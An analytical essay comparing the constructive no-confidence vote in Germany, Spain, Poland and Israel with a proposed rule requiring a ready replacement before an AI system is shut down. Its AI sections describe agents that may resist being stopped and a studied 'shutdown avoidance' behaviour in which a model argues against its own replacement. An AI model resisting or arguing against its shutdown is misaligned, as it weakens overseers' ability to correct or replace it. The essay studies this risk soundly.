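# The constructive no-confidence rule as a model for shutting down or replacing AI systems

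## The rule and the question it raises for AI systems

In a constructive vote of no confidence, a parliament removes its head of government by electing a successor. Members who want the incumbent gone must therefore agree on a replacement. West Germany wrote the rule into its constitution in 1949, and a handful of other parliamentary democracies have since adopted versions of it.

Companies, hospitals and public offices use AI systems for work that people depend on, and the makers of these systems regularly switch them off. This raises a similar question about whether anyone who wants to switch off an AI system should first have to show what will replace it.

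### Removing a government with and without a successor

In a parliamentary democracy, a government holds office only while parliament supports or at least tolerates it. This support is called confidence. In an ordinary vote of no confidence, parliament withdraws its support without naming a successor. Either the government then resigns or the country holds a new election. The outcome depends on the country's rules and the political situation at the time, according to *Government Formation and Removal Mechanisms*, a primer for people who write constitutions, carried by ConstitutionNet (2017). In the meantime, the defeated ministers usually keep running the ministries as caretakers.

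The constructive vote combines removal and appointment in one ballot. Rahat and Friedberg's *Constructive Motions of No-Confidence*, written for the Israel Democracy Institute, explains that an opposition proposing such a motion must also show that it can form a new government. The model text is Article 67 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. Article 68 covers confidence votes that a chancellor calls. The two articles together are meant to create a viable government, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 25 August 2005*.

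Suppose a government holds 40 seats in a parliament of 100, and two opposition blocs, hostile to the government and to each other, hold 35 and 25. Under the ordinary rule, both blocs vote to remove the government and it falls, 60 to 40. Under the constructive rule, the motion must also name a new head of government, and it needs 51 votes to pass. Neither bloc will back the other's candidate, so the larger bloc's leader falls 16 votes short and the smaller bloc's leader 26. The government stays in office even though 60 members oppose it.

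Those 60 members are a negative majority, meaning they agree on removing the incumbent but not on a replacement. A primer on ConstitutionNet describes the danger as a "temporary alliance of opposing extremes". Their 60 votes would be enough to pass an ordinary no-confidence vote, even in a parliament that requires a majority of all its members, so the government survives only because they don't agree on a successor. It needs no minimum number of seats to survive this way. The result would be the same if the government held 2 seats and each bloc held 49.

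Defenders of the rule can point out that if the 60–40 vote removed the government, the blocs would still not agree, the old ministers would carry on as caretakers, and an election might return much the same parliament. The rule keeps the government in office, but the same 60 members can still vote down its budget and every bill it proposes. The primer describes a general trade-off in which a country risks instability if removal is too easy, and a government stops being accountable if removal is too hard. It also warns against making it easy to remove a government but difficult to form another. A constructive vote prevents this by requiring parliament to choose a new government in the same vote that removes the old one.

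Constitutions also restrict removal in other ways, such as waiting periods, a minimum number of sponsors for a motion, or a limit on how soon members can try again. These delay a majority that agrees only on removing the government, but it can still succeed by waiting. A successor requirement can block that majority for as long as its members disagree on a replacement. The same distinction applies to AI, where companies commonly give notice before they switch off a model but nobody requires them to have a replacement.

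### Four things "shutdown" can mean

People use "shutdown" for at least four acts: retiring a model, suspending access to it, withdrawing it for good, and stopping an agent during a task. Which of these a party can perform depends on what it controls. The developer makes the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

| Act | Developer | Deployer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
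| Retiring a model | Can do it for every customer of its own service | Can only stop using the model | Plays no part |
| Suspending access | Can cut off one customer or all of them | Can switch the system off in its own work | Can order either to stop, where the law allows |
| Withdrawing a model for good | Can end its own service, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded | Can drop the system and delete any copy it holds | Can order either to do so, where the law allows |
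| Stopping an agent during a task | Can cut off the model the agent runs on | Can end the job and revoke the agent's accounts | Can act only through an order, probably too late for the task in hand |

Retirement is a routine withdrawal that the developer plans and announces, usually because newer models exist. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list for customers who use its Claude models, calls a model "deprecated" once it has a retirement date and a recommended replacement, and "retired" once requests to it fail. Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. OpenAI follows a similar sequence. On 2 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down an image model, gpt-image-1-mini, on 1 December, and it recommended two newer models. For models on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months' notice before a model is withdrawn.

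Companies that host other firms' models can retire them too. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* set 30 November 2026 as the last day on its platform for seven models from five developers and suggested a replacement for each. It suggested replacing Mistral Medium 3 with Mistral Small 4, which, judging by its name, is from a lighter range.

This practice is only a custom, though it resembles a successor rule. Microsoft's list of upcoming retirements has a column for the suggested replacement, but the entry for one image generator is "N/A", and its retirement date of 31 July 2026 stood anyway. Retirement is also the easy case, because a newer model usually exists already and is the reason for dropping the older one. When OpenAI announced a batch of shutdowns in 2026, its *Deprecation notice* gave reliability and simpler model selection as the reasons and did not mention any loss of confidence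 in the models.

A suspension is a reversible stop that is meant to be temporary. A withdrawal takes a system out of use with no promise that it will return. Many withdrawals, unlike retirements, are unplanned. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind in institutions, lists among the causes political trouble, a vendor pulling out, action by a regulator, public backlash and a serious incident. Any of these can force a withdrawal before a successor is ready. When a model is shut off, outsiders may not know whether it has been suspended or withdrawn. For example, the two Claude models that Anthropic withdrew on a US government order in June 2026 were back within three weeks.

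The remaining act is stopping an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. This ends one running job, perhaps with half the invoices paid, while the underlying model stays available to everyone else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the stop as a legal act, in which the person or firm the agent works for revokes its authority. Citing the legal scholar Noam Kolt, the paper says this can be costly or impractical because the stop may cause large economic losses, the agent may be able to resist it, and any sub-agents it has given work to may each have to be stopped separately. Speed matters here in a way it does not with retirements. The paper describes a hardware design by the chipmaker NVIDIA that, the company says, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its trying to leave its boundary. Nobody can vet a replacement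 in that time, so one would have to be standing by already.

### Successor and fallback

A successor is the system or person meant to take over permanently. A fallback is a tested stopgap that takes over immediately while the search for a successor continues. It can be an older model, a simpler program or human staff.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to sort incoming brain scans by urgency, and the model begins to miss strokes. As a fallback, radiologists can read the scans in order of arrival. This is slower than the model was when it worked, but it can start the same afternoon if the hospital has kept a rota for it and tried it out. A successor would be another model tested on the hospital's own scans, and finding and testing one could take months. If the hospital must have a successor before it may stop using the faulty model, that model keeps sorting scans until the successor is ready.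 If only a fallback is required, the hospital can stop using the model today, because it could prepare the fallback long before anything went wrong.

Parliaments also have a fallback, the caretaker government, and the constructive vote exists partly to avoid needing one. They can require a full successor because candidates are easy to find, usually starting with the leader of the opposition. A deployer has no replacement ready unless it has paid for one. A caretaker government usually consists of the people parliament has just voted out, so the nearest equivalent for AI would be to leave the distrusted model running with fewer permissions. That might be acceptable for a model that has become unreliable, but it would be a poor idea for one that someone suspects of sabotage.

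In a constructive vote, a replacement is "vetted" by the ballot itself, since a candidate who wins 51 of 100 votes has met the rule's only requirement. A replacement recommended in a developer's table has been vetted much less. The recommendation is the developer's view of which model comes closest, and a hospital still has to find out whether that model can sort its scans.

### The successor rule and its two risks

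Under the successor rule, which applies the constructive vote to AI, nobody may withdraw or stop an AI system until a vetted replacement is ready. The strict reading requires that replacement to be a successor, but a looser version would accept a fallback.

Negative majorities can form against an AI system, as they can in a parliament. Suppose a hospital's doctors, IT department and finance office all want to remove a model that sorts scans. The doctors want people to do the work, the IT department wants last year's version back, and the finance office has found a cheaper rival. If they don't have to agree on a successor first, they can remove the model immediately and keep arguing about what should replace it. Under the strict rule, the model stays until they agree on a replacement.

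The rule has to balance the risk of a gap in a service people depend on against the risk of leaving a harmful system running because nothing can replace it. Dependence on the system increases both risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how people could lose control of AI, describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper's remedies are independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested changeover procedures. These reduce both risks by making it less disruptive to stop the system.

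A successor rule does not by itself supply a replacement. Where none exists, there is already practical pressure to keep the system running, and the rule adds a legal bar on stopping it. A defender could answer that the bar gives people a reason to prepare a replacement in good time, as an opposition party prepares to govern. That depends on who has to prepare it. An opposition party wants the office it is preparing for, whereas a regulator or a worried safety team that wants a model stopped may have neither the money nor the means to build another.

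### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the constructive vote of no confidence to AI systems. One reason may be that few people have treated shutting down an AI system as a governance question. *AI Debris* finds that current governance frameworks focus on systems in use and treat shutdown as a purely technical process.

The closest published idea comes from defence. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that armed forces should design for "replaceability", meaning that a military system can swap one AI model for another, or run in a degraded fallback mode, without losing human authority, its audit trail or the continuity of policy. The paper proposes converting every model's output into a common format so that command software does not come to depend on one supplier's quirks. It would also put red lines and escalation thresholds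 in the state's own software, not only in the supplier's, and specify what happens when a model becomes unavailable. A system that halts in every such case may be safer than one that carries on unchecked, the paper says, but it is brittle if nothing can replace the missing model. Like the successor rule, this proposal is concerned with continuity, but it requires the state to have a replacement ready from the start and does not make the power to stop a model conditional on having one.

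Other work gives reasons to be wary of any such condition. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) sets out six tests for proposals to give an AI agent a role in governing. One test requires that those the agent governs be able to shut it down or correct it, with both technical and legal guarantees. According to the paper, this test has no counterpart in institutions run by people. A successor rule could leave shutdown technically possible but forbid it until a replacement has been chosen.

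*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a behaviour called shutdown avoidance, in which a user is considering replacing or scaling back an AI system and the model argues against it. The arguments it lists are the risks of the transition, the money already spent, the loss of institutional memory, a drop in capability and users' dependence on the system. A successor rule would rest on several of the same considerations, and they can be sound. But under such a rule, a deployer that asks its current model whether a replacement is ready is taking advice that could determine whether that same model stays in use.

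*Who Can Say No?* (2026) would reverse the default. It proposes a register that ties each agent to one named person, who states in a single line what the agent is for. The agent gets only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and its entry has an expiry date. The paper's reason is that an agent keeps carrying out a stored instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Anyone who wants the agent to continue has to renew the entry. If nobody does, the agent stops on the expiry date, even if no replacement is ready.

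## Germany: removing a chancellor only by electing the next

Germany's rule is a reaction to the Weimar Republic, a democracy that lasted from 1919 until the Nazis destroyed it in 1933. The republic had about twenty cabinets in that time. In 1948, delegates from the West German states met as the Parliamentary Council to write a new constitution, the Basic Law. Some of them had lived through the republic's crises, and they wanted chancellors to last longer. Among other changes, they revised how parliament could dismiss a chancellor.

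### Enemies who could vote together

Article 54 of the Weimar constitution required the chancellor and each minister to have the confidence of the Reichstag, the parliament, and to resign if the Reichstag withdrew it by an express resolution. The resolution did not have to name a successor. The president could also appoint and dismiss chancellors, and did not need a workable alternative before dismissing one.

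Wilhelm Marx lost office this way in December 1926. He led a minority cabinet of centre parties, with the Social Democrats to its left and the Nationalists to its right. That month a leading Social Democrat, Philipp Scheidemann, revealed that the army was secretly arming, according to the chronology in Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Weimar Republic*. Time's *Christmas Crisis*, a news report from the same weeks, reports that the Social Democrats then attacked the defence minister, Otto Gessler, for using his secret resources for reactionary ends, while the Nationalists, who had hoped he was building an army of revenge, found him half-hearted. Both parties also resented having no seats in the cabinet. They voted together and removed Marx by 249 to 171.

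The parties that had voted Marx out had no joint candidate to replace him. President Paul von Hindenburg told Marx to stay on as caretaker. Six weeks later, at the end of January 1927, Marx formed another cabinet, this time including the Nationalists.

In the summer 1932 election, the Nazis and the Communists won a combined majority of the seats in the Reichstag. They could dismiss any cabinet but would never form one together. The Federal Constitutional Court says that this election made parliamentary government practically impossible. In 1972, former chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that the framers of the Basic Law had good reason to reject a vote that let mixed majorities topple a government they could not or would not replace (*183. Sitzung*, the Bundestag's verbatim record of that day).

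### How many cabinets fell this way

It is less clear that such votes did much of the damage. The jurist Edmund Brandt (1981), in *Die Bedeutung parlamentarischer Vertrauensregelungen*, complained that scholars had hardly examined how far Article 54 was responsible for the failure of Weimar cabinets. He singled out three for closer study:

- Gustav Stresemann resigned in November 1923 after losing a confidence vote by 155 to 230. He had forced that vote himself, and Time reported that he knew he would lose it.
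- Hans Luther resigned in May 1926 after the Reichstag censured him over a decree on flags.
- Marx fell that December to an ordinary motion of no confidence.

No-confidence votes brought down only three of about twenty cabinets. The index to the Reichstagsprotokolle, the parliament's printed proceedings, has an entry from the late 1920s for a remark on how rarely such a vote had toppled a government. The most lopsided vote, 512 to 42 against Franz von Papen in September 1932, had no legal effect because Hindenburg had already signed an order dissolving the Reichstag. Most of the other cabinets ended because a coalition party walked out, an election was held or the president withdrew his support.

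This count probably understates the effect of Article 54, because a chancellor who expected to lose a vote could resign first, and lists of no-confidence votes omit such resignations. Still, a constructive rule could not have protected a chancellor from the president. Heinrich Brüning governed from 1930 because the Social Democrats tolerated him to prevent something worse, and he lost office in May 1932 when President Hindenburg withdrew his support.

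In a separate change, the Basic Law took away most of the president's power over the chancellor and had the Bundestag elect the chancellor instead, according to *The Federal Republic of Germany*, the Bundestag's short history of the parliament. The same history says majorities became easier to form because the parties became broader and because, from 1953, a party generally needed 5% of the national vote to enter parliament. With so much changing at once, we cannot tell from West Germany's stability how much Article 67 contributed. Measuring that requires a comparison with other countries.

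### The Prussian precedent and the drafters' choice

According to most accounts of the rule's origin, Prussia, by far the largest German state, had an early version of it. Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, headed the Prussian government from 1920 to 1932 with only two interruptions, while national chancellors changed often. But Prussia also had a coalition of parties that wanted to govern together, so its constitution only partly explains this stability.

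Shortly before the Prussian state election of April 1932, the outgoing parliament changed its rules so that only an absolute majority could elect a new minister-president. The Nazis and the Communists together won a majority of the seats but couldn't agree on a successor, so Braun's cabinet stayed in office as a caretaker. In July, Papen's national government deposed it by emergency decree. The rule had kept Braun's opponents in parliament from replacing him, but it couldn't prevent the national government from removing him without parliament's votes.

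Carlo Schmid, a Social Democratic lawyer and a leading member of the Parliamentary Council, usually gets the main credit for bringing the idea into the Basic Law. In his 1972 speech, Kiesinger mentioned another Social Democrat, Walter Menzel, who had told the Council that the vote of no confidence had become a destructive tool and that the Council should turn it back into a weapon for a parliament with positive aims.

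The drafters knew that the rule could keep a chancellor in office after he had lost his majority. The Court's judgment recounts a committee meeting on 16 December 1948 at which members worried about such a chancellor "sticking to his chair" while the Bundestag could not agree on anyone else. An earlier draft would have let the Bundestag force new elections through a no-confidence vote that named no successor. The committee removed that proposal because it considered elections against the chancellor's will the greater danger.

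The experience of 1930 helps explain why the drafters accepted the risk of a chancellor without a majority to avoid repeated elections. Hindenburg dissolved a Reichstag in which, according to the Court, the parties loyal to the constitution still had a solid majority. In the election that followed, the Nazis won 18.3% of the vote and the Communists rose from 10.6% to 13.1%. The drafters could conclude that early elections in a crisis help radicals.

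### Article 67, step by step

Removing a chancellor takes four steps.

1. Members of the Bundestag propose a motion that names the successor. The 1972 motion asked the Bundestag to elect Rainer Barzel and to request that the president dismiss Willy Brandt, all in one resolution.
2. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. This rules out a surprise vote while members are away.
3. Members vote by secret ballot on the one name in the motion. The candidate needs a majority of all members of the Bundestag, so staying away or abstaining has the same effect as voting no.
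4. If the candidate wins, the president must dismiss the chancellor and appoint the winner, and has no discretion to refuse.

The Bundestag can use this procedure only against the chancellor. Bayerische Landeszentrale für politische Bildungsarbeit, a Bavarian agency for civic education, notes that the Weimar parliament could also withdraw its confidence from individual ministers. Today ministers lose office when the chancellor does. Lawyers have argued over whether the Bundestag may pass a plain resolution of disapproval, which would remove nobody. Edmund Brandt thinks any limit on parliament's means of influencing a government needs a special reason, and Article 67 limits them severely.

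Article 69 covers the time between one chancellor and the next. A chancellor's term ends at the latest when a newly elected Bundestag first meets. If the president asks, the outgoing chancellor must then keep running the government until the president appoints a successor. Under Weimar, whether an outgoing government stayed on was open to negotiation. Time's *Luther Rests* reports that in 1926 Luther's cabinet refused to carry on even temporarily, and Hindenburg had to find an interim chancellor.

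Article 69 matters mainly after elections and resignations. Angela Merkel governed as caretaker from October 2017 to March 2018 while the parties negotiated a coalition. Such a caretaker has no vote of confidence from the new parliament, and lawyers dispute whether the Bundestag could use Article 67 to remove one.

### April 1972: two votes short

The Bundestag data handbook's entry *Konstruktives Misstrauensvotum* (2014) lists only two motions under Article 67 since 1949. State parliaments have similar rules, and Kiesinger noted in 1972 that parties then in Brandt's coalition had twice used North Rhine-Westphalia's rule to bring down a government there.

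Brandt, a Social Democrat, governed with the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). His treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland divided the country and led some members to leave his coalition, several of them for the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU). Grau reconstructs the opposition's vote count in *Auf der Suche nach den fehlenden Stimmen 1972*, a study of the vote and its aftermath. Defections had brought the CDU/CSU to 246 seats. A member who had just left the FDP made 247, and the opposition hoped for three more votes from critics still inside the coalition. With 496 voting members, Barzel needed 249.

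The Social Democratic leaders told most of their members to stay in their seats. This had the same effect as voting no, and unlike a secret ballot, it let the leaders see who might be defecting. Only 260 of the members entitled to vote cast a ballot. Barzel got 247 votes in favour, with 10 against and 3 abstentions. He was two votes short of the majority he needed, so Brandt stayed in office.

Barzel had expected more votes, and suspicion fell on his own side. In 1973 Julius Steiner, a former CDU member, said that he had abstained and that Karl Wienand, a Social Democratic party manager, had paid him 50,000 marks. Steiner had deposited exactly that sum in his bank account the day after the vote. Wienand denied paying him. A parliamentary inquiry met 49 times and heard 50 witnesses but proved nothing. In 1977 a court in Bonn fined Steiner for false testimony about how Wienand had handed over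 the money.

After East Germany collapsed, former officers of its secret police, the Stasi, said they had supplied 50,000 marks for Steiner, and their former spy chief, Markus Wolf, confirmed it. East Germany had an interest in keeping Brandt in office because his treaties promised it recognition. Grau treats it as established that Steiner was bribed. He thinks Leo Wagner, a CSU member, probably also abstained, but finds no clear proof that anyone paid Wagner to.

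Steiner's vote alone would have brought Barzel to 248, still one short, so the proven bribe cannot by itself explain the result. Nobody has established why the other vote was missing. The episode also shows a weakness of the high threshold. When a motion needs nearly every vote its supporters can find, an outsider can keep the incumbent in office by buying just one or two abstentions.

The close result also raised the question of whether Barzel could have governed if he had won. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, Brandt's interior minister, asked in the debate how the country would manage under a new government without a secure majority. Article 67 requires a majority only on the day of the vote and cannot guarantee that it will last. The day after Brandt survived, his office's budget failed in the Bundestag on a 247 to 247 tie. Brandt could not count on a majority to govern, and the opposition could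 not replace him.

### October 1982: a successor with a majority

The second attempt worked because the FDP had already agreed to govern with the CDU/CSU. It had fallen out with its coalition partner, the Social Democratic chancellor Helmut Schmidt, mainly over economic policy. On 1 October 1982 the Bundestag elected Helmut Kohl with 256 votes, seven more than the 249 he needed. Kohl replaced Schmidt with no gap between governments, as the rule's drafters had intended.

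Many voters were uneasy about the change. The FDP had campaigned two years earlier on continuing with Schmidt, and now Kohl, from the opposing side, was chancellor without an election. The Constitutional Court later noted that critics questioned the legitimacy of the change more than its legality. Kohl wanted an election to confirm him, but the Bundestag cannot dissolve itself and a chancellor cannot simply call an early election. Since he had a majority, the only practical way to bring about an election was to lose a confidence vote on purpose.

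### Losing a confidence vote on purpose

Under Article 68, a chancellor can ask the Bundestag for a vote of confidence and can attach it to a bill. The same 48-hour wait applies. A chancellor who does not win the votes of a majority of all members may stay in office with a minority government, resign, or propose that the president dissolve the Bundestag. The president then has 21 days to decide. If the Bundestag elects another chancellor before the dissolution, the president can no longer dissolve it. An election must follow within 60 days of a dissolution, according to *The vote of confidence* (2024), an explainer on deutschland.de.

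Schmidt in early 1982 and Gerhard Schröder in 2001 used the article to pressure their own members to fall into line, and they wanted to win the vote. In the other four votes up to the end of 2024, the chancellor meant to lose.

| Chancellor and date of vote | Votes for | Votes needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willy Brandt, September 1972 | 233 | 249 | Election in November 1972, which Brandt won |
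| Helmut Kohl, December 1982 | 8 | 249 | Election in March 1983, which Kohl won |
| Gerhard Schröder, July 2005 | 151 | 301 | Election in September 2005, after which Angela Merkel became chancellor |
| Olaf Scholz, December 2024 | 207 | 367 | Election in February 2025, after which Friedrich Merz became chancellor |

Chancellors have deliberately lost confidence votes by having their allies withhold support. In 1972 Brandt's ministers did not vote, which was enough for him to lose. In 1982 most of Kohl's coalition abstained, weeks after electing him.

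Brandt and Scholz really had lost their majorities. Scholz dismissed his finance minister, the FDP leader Christian Lindner, in November 2024, and the FDP left the coalition. The opposition leader, Merz, could not use Article 67 to replace Scholz because the CDU/CSU and the FDP together held fewer than 300 of the 733 seats and Merz refused to work with the far-right AfD. Scholz first planned the confidence vote for mid-January. The opposition wanted it at once but had no power to set the date, and the two sides settled on 16 December.

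Kohl and Schröder still had majorities on paper, and members of the Bundestag challenged both dissolutions in court. The judges allowed Kohl's in 1983. In 2005 they had to decide the limits on a chancellor's power to seek a dissolution.

### What the Constitutional Court allowed in 2005

Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had 304 of 601 seats, three more than a majority required. His party had lost one state election after another, most recently in North Rhine-Westphalia, where it had governed since 1966. He told the Bundestag that his labour and welfare reforms had split his party and that he could no longer rely on its steady support. He also complained that the opposition was blocking his laws in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. Two members of his own coalition, Jelena Hoffmann and Werner Schulz, argued that he had not lost his majority and that the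 president should have refused to dissolve the Bundestag.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their case on 25 August 2005. It held that a chancellor may seek a defeat under Article 68 only if the government has lost its "viability", meaning that the chancellor can no longer count on a majority for his own policies. Being ahead in the polls or wanting a fresh mandate to put pressure on the Bundesrat is not enough.

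The judges then explained why they would rarely overrule a chancellor who says that the test is met. Members may support a chancellor in public but no longer be willing to vote for his programme. A court can't easily take evidence on such hidden dissent, and making the chancellor prove it in public might worsen the crisis. He does not have to lose votes or resign before asking for a confidence vote. The Court therefore asks only whether the facts clearly favour a different view, and it found that they did not. It also relied on other safeguards. The chancellor has to ask for the vote, the Bundestag has to refuse its confidence, and the president has to agree to dissolve, so any of the three can prevent an election.

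An obvious objection to this reasoning is that the chancellor, the Bundestag and the president may all want the same election, in which case a test of the chancellor's own judgement stops very little. In July 2005 every group in the Bundestag favoured dissolution. Judge Hans-Joachim Jentsch dissented because he saw no sign that Schröder had lost his majority. The Court would reply that judges are badly placed to measure political trust. That may be right, but it means a chancellor can usually satisfy Germany's strict condition for early elections by stating that it is met.

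### Blocking one exit sends pressure to another

Under Article 67, a majority that opposes a chancellor but cannot agree on a successor can no longer remove him. The disagreements that produce such majorities continued, and politicians looked for other ways to settle them. In 1972, Kiesinger told the Bundestag that his party was not afraid of an election but that the Basic Law gave the opposition no power to bring one about. His party tried the constructive vote, failed by two votes, and then helped to block the budget. Five months later, Brandt resolved the deadlock by deliberately losing a confidence vote.

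In 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard, a Christian Democrat, came under pressure from his own party to resign. The FDP left his cabinet, and the Bundestag voted 255 to 246 to ask him to seek a vote of confidence. Erhard refused, as he was entitled to. His party then picked Kiesinger to succeed him and formed a coalition with the Social Democrats. Erhard resigned, and the Bundestag elected Kiesinger in the ordinary way. There was no motion under Article 67, though the possibility of one may have helped persuade Erhard to resign.

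Kohl's vote in December 1982 is weaker evidence for this pattern. He had just come to office through Article 67 and could have gone on governing, so he wanted legitimacy and a larger majority. Schröder's case fits the pattern only if one believes his account of his party. The clearest examples are 1972 and 2024, when the chancellor had no majority and nobody else could assemble one.

In those two cases, the remaining way out was a vote under Article 68, which only the chancellor can request. A chancellor who has lost the majority but prefers to stay can do so for a long time. Article 81 of the Basic Law even lets such a government, with the consent of the president and the Bundesrat, pass urgent laws that the Bundestag has rejected. No government has ever used Article 81. German politics has relied on chancellors preferring to face the voters rather than stay in office without a majority.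 The drafters hoped chancellors would do this but did not require it.

A successor rule for AI systems would probably shift pressure in a similar way. If a hospital were bound by one, doctors who distrusted the scan-sorting model could stop reading its rankings, and managers could stop paying for its upkeep. The model would officially remain in service, but the hospital would have neither a working system nor an approved replacement. A second way to remove the model would avoid this, but it matters who controls it. If only the developer could decide that the model was no longer fit for use, the hospital could ask for a review but not require one, just as the Bundestag in 1966 could ask the chancellor to call a confidence vote but could not force him to.

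## Other countries, and whether the rule makes governments last longer

Six other parliamentary democracies have a version of Germany's rule: Spain, Poland, Hungary, Slovenia, Belgium and Israel. Canada, India and Czechia have discussed adopting one, according to Hazan and Tuttnauer's *Government-Opposition Dynamics and the Constructive Vote of No-Confidence*. The versions differ in how much of the next government a motion must specify and in which other ways of ending a government the constitution allows.

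### Spain: one success in six motions

Article 113 of Spain's 1978 constitution follows the German model. A tenth of the 350 deputies in the Congress, the lower house, must sign a motion. Other deputies then have two days to propose rival candidates. The Congress must wait at least five days before voting, and a candidate needs an absolute majority, normally 176 votes. Deputies who sponsor a failed motion cannot sponsor another in the same parliamentary session. The prime minister cannot call an election while a motion is pending.

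Between 1980 and 2023 the Congress voted on six motions and passed one.

| Date | Prime minister | Candidate | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1980 | Adolfo Suárez | Felipe González | 152 | 166 | 176 |
| March 1987 | Felipe González | Antonio Hernández Mancha | 67 | 194 | 176 |
| June 2017 | Mariano Rajoy | Pablo Iglesias | 82 | 170 | 176 |
| June 2018 | Mariano Rajoy | Pedro Sánchez | 180 | 169 | 176 |
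| October 2020 | Pedro Sánchez | Santiago Abascal | 52 | 298 | 176 |
| March 2023 | Pedro Sánchez | Ramón Tamames | 53 | 201 | 175 |

In 2018 Rajoy led a minority government of the conservative People's Party. That May, a court convicted the party's former treasurer in a large corruption case and ruled that the party had profited. Sánchez's Socialists held fewer than a quarter of the seats, so he needed votes from the left-wing Podemos and from Catalan and Basque nationalists. The five deputies of the Basque Nationalist Party decided the vote, since without them he would have had 175 votes, one short of a majority. They had backed Rajoy's budget a week earlier, and Sánchez promised to keep it.

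That promise shows one benefit of making an opposition name the next prime minister first. The Basque party could ask what the next government would do before voting to remove the current one. But the 180 deputies who backed Sánchez agreed on little else. In February 2019 the Catalan parties helped vote down his own budget, and he called an election less than nine months after taking office.

Most of the failed motions had no chance of passing. The far-right party Vox proposed the last one. Its candidate, Tamames, was an 89-year-old economist from outside the party who promised to call an early election. A party that proposes a motion like this wants the debate or the election more than it wants to govern.

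Spain's regional parliaments have similar rules and have used them more successfully, replacing five regional presidents between 1987 and 1993. The high threshold also mattered in the regions. In Madrid in 1989, 48 deputies voted for the challenger and 40 against, but the motion failed because it needed 49 votes. A motion can also remove a president without passing. In Murcia in 2017 and Madrid in 2018, the regional president resigned before the vote, the Socialists withdrew their motions, and the PP kept both regions under new presidents.

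### 178 votes and no motion

Spain came close to a textbook negative majority in June 2026. Corruption investigations had reached Prime Minister Sánchez's party and inner circle. On 25 June, the Congress passed a non-binding resolution urging him to resign, and to face a confidence vote if he would not call an election, according to *Spain's lower house calls on PM Sanchez to resign over corruption*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Only the prime minister can ask for a confidence vote, and Sánchez did not want one.

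Mezari and Meza Rieder (2026) report in *Terremoto en el Congreso por el giro de Coalición Canaria y Junts* that the resolution got 178 votes. That was two more than a constructive motion needs. The votes came from the PP, Vox, the Catalan separatist party Junts and two small regional parties, according to Diario de Navarra's *El Congreso exige a Sánchez una moción de confianza* (2026).

Those parties had no candidate in common. The PP and Vox had won 170 seats in 2023, six short of a majority, so they needed Junts, which normally opposes both because they reject Catalan independence. The day before the resolution passed, Sánchez dared Junts to join them in a real no-confidence motion, according to Meireles (2026), in *Sánchez desafia Junts a unir-se a PP e Vox*. The PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, had already declined to propose one because he expected Sánchez to win and come out stronger,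 according to Martínez (2026), in *Feijóo se resiste a la moción de censura*.

An ordinary no-confidence vote might not have brought Sánchez down. Junts could support the resolution at little risk because it removed nobody, and the justice minister dismissed it as purely symbolic. Junts might have voted differently if the government's survival had been at stake.

Congress rejected Sánchez's housing measures on 2 October, and three days later he chose to call an election for 29 November, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Spanish PM calls early election after housing crisis defeat*. The PP and Vox won 184 seats, according to Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties win parliamentary majority as vote counting nears completion* (2026). That gave them a majority without Junts, and Sánchez conceded. Five months before the election, 178 members of the old Congress had asked him to leave, but it had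 no majority for a successor.

### Poland: a motion that would have failed anyway

On 17 November 2026 the Sejm, Poland's lower house, voted on a motion to replace Prime Minister Donald Tusk with Marek Jurek, a former speaker of the house. The motion needed 231 of the 460 possible votes. It got 200, with 242 against and no abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *Polish Prime Minister Tusk Keeps Government After 242-200 Vote* (2026). Rozwój Plus, an opposition group led by the former prime minister Mateusz Morawiecki, sponsored the motion. Morawiecki accused the government of weakening democratic institutions in a dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal. Tusk called the motion a political stunt.

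Tusk would have survived an ordinary no-confidence motion too, because the 242 deputies who backed him are more than half of the Sejm. A government's survival counts as evidence for the constructive rule only if most members wanted that government gone, as seems to have been the case in Spain in June.

Morawiecki's group proposed Jurek as the head of an interim government, in effect offering parliament a fallback. The Polish rule allows this because it requires a majority to support a named candidate, however long that person intends to stay in office. Tamames's candidacy in Spain was possible for the same reason.

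### Israel: naming the whole government

Israel adopted a partial form of the constructive no-confidence rule in 2001 and the full version in 2014, as Rahat and Friedberg explain. A motion in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, must now come with a written document that sets out the proposed government's basic guidelines, its members and their ministries. The would-be prime minister signs the document, and every proposed minister must consent. The motion needs 61 of the 120 votes to pass.

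Under the Israeli rule, the opposition has to finish its coalition talks while the incumbent is still in office and can make opposition members better offers. In Spain in 2018, Sánchez chose his ministers after he had won. The Israeli rule would have required him to show them to Podemos, the Catalans and the Basques beforehand, and each might have objected to some of them. But a government formed under the Israeli rule starts work with a programme and a full cabinet.

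Israel has the strictest version of the rule but still held five elections between April 2019 and November 2022. Two of them were held because nobody could form a government after the previous election, which a rule about removal cannot prevent. But the Knesset can also dissolve itself if 61 members vote for a new election, even if they agree on nothing else. It dissolves automatically if it does not pass a budget in time. In June 2022 Naftali Bennett's coalition had lost its majority, and no opponent had 61 votes for another government, so the coalition itself proposed dissolution. The rule did little for stability while the Knesset could dissolve itself, which Germany's Bundestag cannot do.

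A successor rule for AI would need a position on both points. "A replacement is ready" could mean that somebody has named another model, as in Spain, or that the other model is installed and tested and staff know how to use it, which is closer to Israel. The second standard would make the changeover safer, but it would keep a faulty model in use for longer.

### How much longer governments last

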